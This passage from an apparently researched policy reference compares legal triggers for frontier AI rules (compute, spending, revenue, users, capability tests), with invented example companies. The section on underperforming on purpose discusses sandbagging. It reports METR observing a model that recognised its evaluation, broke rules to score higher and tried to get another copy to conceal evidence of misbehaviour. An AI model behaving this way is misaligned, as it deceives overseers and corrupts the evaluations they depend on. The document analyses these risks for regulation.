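With GPT-4o as the reference, the score covers DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1-405B, and the EU's compute threshold does the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 is the more capable model and used roughly a tenth of the compute. If pretraining stalls, the main attraction of a capability trigger is that it applies regardless of how the developer achieved the capability.

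The choice of reference model greatly affects how many models are covered. Nine of the 33 models match or exceed GPT-4o, but only two match or exceed o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration and wrote that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice to the regulator, so it is a political decision about how many companies to cover, as with a compute threshold.

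DeepSeek-R1 is one of the strongest reasoning models in the table but ranks 31st of 33. It kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer, and Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their testing of it was broken. A regulator would presumably notice a result this wrong, but a smaller error of the same kind could go unnoticed. Any capability test for reasoning models also has to set how long the model may think. A low limit understates the model's capability, whereas a generous one makes the test more expensive. Two regulators with different limits could classify the same model differently.

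The ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to the results. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. With only two of the four benchmarks, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher. But a legal trigger must classify models near the line correctly, and a stable overall order doesn't guarantee that. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have crossed the line if it had done 1.6 percentage points better on GPQA-diamond.

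Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest fixed testing instructions to reduce such differences. For most of the question sets, the tester would average three runs, give the model no worked examples and let it reason before answering. This makes results comparable, which is enough for the AI Act's standard of matching the most advanced models. But it doesn't show the most a model can do, and someone who wants to misuse the model can spend weeks on better prompts and tools.

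*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a model is general enough for the Act's rules to apply in the first place. It suggests rating how much of each ability the test items demand and combining a model's results across several fields into one measure of generality. Both studies belong to a collection of six that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published in October 2025 to inform work under the Act, and they don't represent the Commission's position.

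Heim and Koessler considered a related measure, effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the operations, each operation counts as four. They advised regulators not to use it for now, because nobody agrees on which performance measure to compare, and verifying the figure would require access to a company's trade secrets.

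### Underperforming on purpose

A developer near a capability threshold has a reason to score low. It could train the model to fail particular questions, which researchers call sandbagging, or test it badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result using the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

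They also expect commercial pressure to help, since customers read a low score as a sign of a weak product. This argument is reasonable for a company that sells access to its model, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory like Elm, which has no customers and uses its model only for its own research. A company could also publish a high score from its own elaborate test while submitting a low one from the official procedure, although the gap would give the regulator a reason to look more closely.

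The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In METR's tests the model broke rules to score higher, which isn't evidence that it hid any ability. But a model that can recognise a test could hide its abilities, and METR worries that later models may learn to evade detection.

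Researchers disagree about whether capability or training compute is easier to check. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeat a test of risk, whereas checking training compute may require access to data about the developer's computers. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is easier to check, because regulators lack the expertise to test capabilities and few independent testers exist. Both can be right, because anyone can repeat a simple benchmark on a public model, but a serious test for dangerous capabilities needs a version without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR such a version, but it need not give one to a regulator unless the law requires it.

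### Testing for the danger itself

A model's general capability is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Vanschoren argues that a model behind the frontier on general benchmarks may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a nuclear weapon. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with safety benchmarks, which test for particular harms. Models would take cheap tests first. Expensive tests would follow only for models that did well on the cheap ones, showed warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or were meant for high-risk uses.

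This would still miss the small specialised model that Governor Newsom worried about in his veto message, unless its developer said it was for a high-risk use. Another problem is that many safety benchmarks, such as AILuminate, measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If a good result exempted a developer, a model with strong safeguards would fall outside the law that required the developer to maintain them. A legal trigger should therefore use tests of the model with its safeguards switched off.

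Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control much less so. Recent results support him on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack a simulated computer network, and its results in April and May 2026 showed clear differences between models. Such a test has an unusually clear outcome because the attack either reaches its target or doesn't. Biology has no equivalent, since nobody can safely test whether a model's instructions would produce a working weapon. A law could start with a capability trigger for cyberattacks alone, but that would leave out the other dangers.

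### Developers' own classifications

The leading companies already sort their models by dangerous capability. Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the first of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second.

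Companies can make these classifications before release, using evidence that no outsider has. The classifications already have some legal effect, because SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's published framework binding. California could therefore fine OpenAI for giving a Critical model weaker protection than its framework promised. In this example, a test result determines which safeguards a company must use once its compute and revenue have brought it under the law.

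Using the same classifications to decide whether a company is covered would be much harder. Each company writes its own levels, so OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's second threshold don't mean the same thing. A company with no framework would never reach a level. A covered company could also raise its own thresholds, as SB 53 allows.

A capability trigger would also give companies a reason not to declare dangerous capabilities. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and the same applies to any capability level that brings audits and fines. OpenAI and Anthropic did declare dangerous capabilities, which is some evidence that companies won't always hide bad news. But declaring probably didn't bring either company under a new law, because their compute and revenue probably already put them under the state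 laws. A better test would be a small company that could avoid all regulation by finding that its model was slightly less capable. An earlier AI rule in New York required audits but let companies decide whether it covered them. Bommasani and colleagues report widespread "null compliance" with that rule, meaning that when an audit was missing, nobody could tell whether the company had broken the rule or decided it didn't apply.

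A law could reduce the incentive by basing duties on test results instead of the declaration. The government would define the dangerous capability and require every developer above a fairly low compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, to run specified tests and file the results. The law would penalize false filings, and the regulator could retest models. The EU's notification duty comes closest, but it doesn't specify the tests.

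Outside testers would need their own legal rights. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

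## Which criteria still work if pretraining stalls?

Capability tests come late and can give different results for the same model, so legislators will probably keep relying on figures that a company can take from its own plans and accounts. A pretraining stall would change some of these figures much faster than others. A developer can cut the compute of its next training run by 80% with one decision, while its revenue, staff and most of its budget stay the same.

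### Four cases

Three invented companies, one of them at two points in time, show how the laws and bills would respond:

- **Ginkgo, old flagship.** Ginkgo earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Its flagship model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train.
- **Ginkgo, new flagship.** A year later, Ginkgo trains a new model from scratch with only 6 × 10^25 operations. The model beats the old one by reasoning for much longer before it answers. Ginkgo's finances haven't changed.
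- **Hazel.** This start-up spent $4 billion on AI development in two years, earned $20 million in total and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- **Ivy.** Ivy distilled its model from another company's flagship with 8 × 10^24 operations, including those that generated the training data. The model has 40,000 registered business users in the EU. Ivy earns $120 million a year and spends $60 million on AI development.

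At $2 per chip-hour, the four training runs cost about $417 million, $83 million, $278 million and $11 million. All three companies offer their models in the EU and the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so office location makes little difference.

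| Law or bill | Ginkgo, old flagship | Ginkgo, new flagship | Hazel | Ivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | all duties | no duties for this model | lighter duties | none |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | covered | not covered | covered | not covered |
| RAISE Act, original version | covered | covered only if distilled from a covered model | covered | model qualifies, but Ivy has no duties |
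| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | covered | covered only if a chip-hour costs more than $2.40 | covered | not covered |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | all duties | no duties for this model | probably none | none |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | very large tier | no duties for this model | lowest tier | none |
| Anthropic's framework | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
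| EU AI Act | presumed systemic-risk | presumed systemic-risk | presumed systemic-risk | in practice, only by designation |

#### Ginkgo keeps its status but not its duties

Ginkgo remains a large frontier developer under SB 53 after it releases the new flagship, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no end date. But most of the duties concern its frontier models, and the new flagship isn't one. Ginkgo wouldn't have to publish a report when releasing the flagship, include it in the safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using it internally. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk probably wouldn't cover statements about the flagship either, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model.

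The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap. It also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model, so Ginkgo would no longer need to file one if it withdrew its old flagship. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule has nearly the same wording.

Illinois differs slightly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before the governor signed it, defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. Because the definition is in the present tense, Ginkgo could argue that it stopped being a frontier developer when it stopped training such models. The same text encourages but doesn't require developers to report safety incidents involving models below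 the threshold, so legislators evidently thought such incidents could happen.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Ginkgo would still need regular outside assessments, but the assessor might focus on the old flagship model while customers used the new one.

Ginkgo could avoid the duties for the new model only because it trained that model from scratch. If it had started from the old flagship's weights and added 6 × 10^25 operations, the total would have been 3.6 × 10^26, and every US law in the table that uses compute would have covered the new model.

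#### Hazel has money but no sales

Hazel has spent four times what the FRONTIER Act requires for its large tier, but it falls $30 million short of the revenue condition. The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was even more lenient. It set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and had a revenue test even for the lowest tier.

A single $31 million contract could make Hazel a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the test repeats on the first day of each month. A new large developer then has 90 days, or until a year after enactment if that is later, to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Hazel could postpone becoming a large developer by giving its customer access as part of an investment. In California, the same contract would make no difference, and Hazel could remain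 in the lighter tier for years.

#### Ivy can only be designated

No American law or bill in the table imposes duties on Ivy. The original RAISE Act comes closest, because Ivy's $11 million run exceeds the act's $5 million minimum for distilled models. But the duties would begin only once Ivy's total spending passed $100 million, which would take about nine such runs.

In the EU, Ivy's 40,000 business users are four times the number at which the AI Act presumes a high market impact, but that presumption alone doesn't classify Ivy's model. The model is classified only if the Commission designates it or Ivy declares that it matches the world's best, which Ivy has little reason to do.

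In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted that this would work for companies outside the leading group. He argued that the EU's rules implicitly assume a few well-known leaders that officials can watch, and that the compute threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests because the AI Office has limited staff. Ivy's popularity would help officials find it, but a company that distilled an equally capable model for 200 customers would be much harder to notice.

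### The opposite error

A trigger can also cover a company that adds almost no danger. Juniper, a bank with $60 billion in annual revenue, trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for about $167 million. The model performs about as well as the leading models from two years earlier. Juniper has spent $400 million on AI development over 36 months and doesn't sell AI.

SB 53 would put Juniper in the heavier tier as soon as it began training, requiring a binding safety framework and regular summaries of the risks of internal use. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier because it spent less than $1 billion. Neither Anthropic's framework nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover Juniper. In the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and argue that its model was an exception.

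Under SB 53, the bank Juniper has to document a mediocre model, while Ginkgo can release a much better one without a report. The combination of tests causes this problem because Juniper's revenue comes from loans and its training run was large but inefficient. A spending test handles this case well because a company that isn't trying to compete at the frontier seldom spends billions on AI development.

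This error does much less harm than missing a dangerous model, as long as the duties mostly involve publishing documents. It would matter more if the duties included outside assessments twice a year or if regulators had to read reports from 100 companies like Juniper.

### The reinforcement learning scenario

Training compute, run cost and development spending all rise if developers keep pretraining constant and put more compute into reinforcement learning. Most existing tests therefore continue to work, as long as they count every stage of training.

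Repeated distillation is an exception. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how developers could use inference during training. A model reasons at length to produce better answers than it could give immediately, and a new model is trained to produce those answers directly. The developer then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind trained its Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, this way, using a search through possible moves instead of long reasoning.

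Suppose Ginkgo does four rounds. In each, the current model uses 2 × 10^25 operations to generate answers, and a fresh model trains on them with 4 × 10^25.

| What the rule counts | Operations | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final model's training only (the likely US reading) | 4 × 10^25 | $56 million |
| Final model's training plus its private training data (EU) | 6 × 10^25 | $83 million |
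| All four rounds | 2.4 × 10^26 | $333 million |

The final model falls below the US compute threshold, although the whole programme used more than twice the threshold. If Ginkgo kept training the same network in every round, as DeepMind did, the US definitions would probably count the training in all four rounds, a total of 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A test based on development spending would count the full $333 million in either case.

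Revenue and user numbers don't change when developers shift away from pretraining, because they depend on what the company sells. Capability tests reflect the full effect of that shift, because they measure the finished model.

### The inference scenario

Ginkgo's new flagship belongs to this scenario. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing such a model with one that relied on pretraining, using orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

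effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The new flagship used a fifth of the old one's training compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude less. Under this rule, ten times as much inference on each task is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the two models would perform equally well. With 100 times as much inference, the new flagship would perform like a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

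Ord bases this rough rule on research suggesting that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Across that range, Ginkgo would need 5 to 25 times as much inference to make up the difference. Many methods also stop improving beyond some amount of inference, and the gains are largest on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. These methods may therefore raise the danger of cyberattacks sooner than that of biological weapons.

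The cost of a training run is a poor trigger if pretraining stalls. Ginkgo's cost per training run fell from $417 million to $83 million while its model improved. A trigger based on development spending still covers Ginkgo because it counts research on long reasoning, though not the cost of running the model.

A criterion based on user numbers can cover a weaker model and miss a more powerful one. Ord points out that if a developer uses 100 times more inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The most powerful setting may therefore be expensive and have few users, while a weaker model on the same website has millions.

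Revenue still identifies large sellers and may even grow faster, because customers have to pay for the extra chips. Ord suggests that smaller companies could have more room, since the cost of serving each customer would matter more and the cost of development less. Revenue would also become a worse guide to a company's resources, because a developer with $600 million in sales might spend $500 million of that on computation for customers.

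Capability still distinguishes dangerous models from others if the law specifies how much inference a model may use during testing. The law could require tests at the highest setting that the developer sells or uses internally, but a benchmark that costs $1,000 at the normal setting could cost $1 million at a setting that uses 1,000 times as much inference.

### The catch-up scenario

Caputo describes how a stall could increase the number of capable developers. If larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, the leading companies would buy fewer of the chips that pretraining needs, and those chips would become cheaper and easier to get. Researchers might leave to start their own companies. Investors who had put billions into one or two leaders might spread smaller amounts over many start-ups.

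Some of those start-ups would resemble Hazel, with large budgets and few sales, and others would resemble Ivy. A spending test would cover Hazel but not Ivy. A revenue test would put both in the lighter tier or miss them, and a $100 million run-cost test would miss Ivy. A test based on user numbers would cover Ivy because its product sells well, but it would miss a similar company that published its weights and kept no list of users.

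Capability is the only criterion that applies to Ivy for the same reason that Ivy is risky. If Ivy's model can find software vulnerabilities as well as the flagship it copied, a test will detect this regardless of how much Ivy spent.

Spending would still identify the leading companies, but not everyone who mattered a few months later.

Caputo wrote in February 2025, when reports of disappointing training runs were new. Since then, the evidence has supported catching up more than a general stall, so this scenario doesn't depend on Caputo being right about pretraining.

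### The plateau scenario

If capability levelled off and chips got cheaper, more companies like Juniper would cross a fixed compute threshold, but Ginkgo's old flagship model would eventually be cheap enough to fall below a cost threshold.

A regulator could correct the compute threshold by raising it. This is the only scenario that fits the FRONTIER Act's rule that the Commerce Department may raise thresholds but not lower them.

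Development spending would become a much less meaningful criterion. Ginkgo might cut its research budget because further research brought little improvement, but its model would be as capable as before. The bill's 36-month window would only delay this effect.

The EU's capability standard covers models that match the most advanced ones, so it would cover more and more models during a plateau. Caputo suggests that regulators could group models with similar test results or risks and monitor each group, which would save a lot of work if 50 models performed about equally well.

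If pretraining stalls, the number of users would be the most useful criterion. If 50 models have about the same abilities, much of the difference in harm comes from how people use them. Bommasani and colleagues note that the type of use also matters, for example when a model helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care.

| Criterion | Reinforcement learning | Inference | Catch-up | Plateau |
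|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run cost | mostly works if the law counts every stage | fails | fails | fails as chips get cheaper |
| Development spending | works | mostly works | finds the leaders and Hazel, misses Ivy | weakens |
| Revenue | finds large sellers, misses Hazel | finds large sellers, misses Hazel | misses both Hazel and Ivy | finds large sellers, whatever their risk |
| User numbers | unrelated to the change | can mislead | finds popular models only | works for harms that grow with use |
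| Capability | works | works if the law fixes the reasoning limit | works | a fixed level covers almost everyone or no one |

### When the figures become known

A criterion can identify the right companies too late. Suppose Hazel starts training a model in March 2027, finishes in June and releases it in September.

| Criterion | When Hazel knows the result | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
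| Run cost | before March, from its budget | count only the final stage or model, or choose a favourable chip price |
| Development spending | about six months after it began spending $4 billion over two years | book shared chips and staff as operations |
| Revenue under SB 53 | in January 2028 for sales made in 2027 | take investment instead of payment, or use the model only internally |
| User numbers | months after September | sell through resellers or inside other companies' software |
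| Capability | from June, though later tools may raise it | train the model to score low, or test it with little time to think |

Protecting the weights from theft has to begin in March, when only training compute, run cost and development spending are available. A capability result in June is early enough for decisions about release. User numbers come too late for either purpose but soon enough for duties that start after release, such as monitoring misuse.

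Hazel's spending is known early because it passes $1 billion long before the company has anything to test or sell. If the law used a three-year total, a company would also find it hard to avoid the rule by delaying a few invoices. Revenue is the slowest company figure and the easiest for a start-up to postpone legally.

#### Staying below the compute threshold gets cheaper

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a law ends up with a weaker model. If extra compute at inference can improve a model's answers, the developer can recover the lost capability after training, at a cost that depends on how much people use the model.

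Suppose that Hazel trains with 4 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26. It saves 1.6 × 10^26 operations, worth about $222 million, and is outside SB 53. By Ord's rule, it then needs ten times as much inference for each task to reach the same performance. If the larger model would have used *x* operations for inference over its lifetime, the smaller one uses 10*x*, so the extra inference is 9*x*. The two costs are equal when:

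9*x* = 1.6 × 10^26, so *x* ≈ 1.8 × 10^25

A company that serves millions of customers will probably use far more inference compute than that, so avoiding the threshold would cost it money. A laboratory that gives a few hard problems to its own model may use 10^24 operations, in which case it would pay about $12 million for extra inference and save $222 million. The threshold is therefore cheapest to avoid for the laboratories least visible to the public. Anthropic's framework would still cover Hazel, since its run remains above 10^25 operations and it spends $2 billion a year.

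### Proposals to replace or supplement compute

#### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests that compute thresholds could still work if a law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations of pretraining for all models and added a much lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This would cover all four cases, though Ivy only if its model can reason at length. Hazel couldn't avoid the rules by training with 4 × 10^25 operations.

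The rule would also cover many other developers, because 10^24 operations cost only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Long reasoning is now common, so the lower figure would in effect become the general threshold. Ord acknowledges that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries. It could work as a trigger for a light duty, such as running a few tests and filing the results, but it would be a poor basis for audits.

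#### Counting inference

Caputo considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Ginkgo's new flagship would need another 4 × 10^25 operations to reach a threshold of 10^26. If 100,000 chips served its customers at the speed assumed earlier in this reference, that would take about 12 days. Ivy, with 1,000 chips, would need more than seven years. The rule would therefore catch Ginkgo much sooner than Ivy, although Ivy's model might be nearly as dangerous. It would also eventually catch any harmless chatbot with enough customers.

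Caputo also suggests requiring cloud companies to report unusually large uses of inference, such as those that take far more compute than training the model did. If this applied to each customer, someone using Ginkgo's new flagship would have to spend more than $83 million before the cloud company reported anything. A criminal group could probably do a lot of damage for less. Caputo accepts that dangerous uses might not need extraordinary amounts of compute, and that the reporting would intrude more on users than counting training runs does.

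*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises further objections to counting inference compute. Researchers understand much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute. Several companies can run parts of a task in parallel, and one agent can store intermediate results that another uses later, so nobody may know how much compute the task used in total.

#### Autonomy or sensitive data

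The same paper proposes regulating AI agents by how autonomously they operate. This trigger would cover Ginkgo's new flagship if the model works for days without supervision, regardless of its training compute. But Ginkgo's customers may decide how much autonomy the model gets. One customer could use it to draft letters while another lets it run a computer network, so the trigger might have to apply to the customer as well as to Ginkgo. Testing autonomy before release would also have the same problem as other capability tests.

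Caputo also discusses triggers based on data, such as stricter rules for models trained on specialised biological data. All four cases would fall outside such a rule unless the developer had used that data. The rule would help with the small specialised models that worried Governor Newsom, which every size test misses. Distillation would weaken it, because Ivy could learn from the answers of a model trained on sensitive data without having the data itself. Caputo thinks data is unlikely to become the main limit on progress.

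#### Covering every model of a covered company

The July 2025 version of SB 53 and Anthropic's framework would each cover Ginkgo's new flagship on the day of its release, without a new criterion, because both extend a covered company's duties to its smaller models. A company like Ginkgo may have dozens of small models, for example for phones, so the law would need a simple way to exempt those that pose no serious risk.

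This change wouldn't help with Ivy, which never crosses a size threshold. Under SB 53, it would give Hazel only the lighter duties for its other models.

#### Registration and public testing

Caputo thinks China may be better prepared for a crowded frontier, because its government has run a registry of algorithms since 2021 and is used to tracking many companies. A registry covering all general-purpose models would list Ivy without anyone having to prove that its model was dangerous. The government would then have to decide which models to test.

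Caputo recommends cheap, automated tests that the government runs or subsidises, with a safety accreditation that could attract customers or lower insurance costs. Ivy might take part because its 40,000 business customers would value the accreditation. Hazel has few customers, so it would have less reason to take part. Caputo also warns that a government with detailed oversight of AI could abuse it.

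#### Controls where people use the model

Another approach places duties on companies that run models for others. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train advanced AI, and argues that similar checks could apply to inference. Checks on inference are harder because it involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and monitoring them affects users' privacy.

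Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed on five. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself. Such controls could cover Ginkgo's new flagship and Ivy's model while those companies or a cloud provider ran the models. If Ivy published its model's weights, users could run the model on their own computers and remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it.
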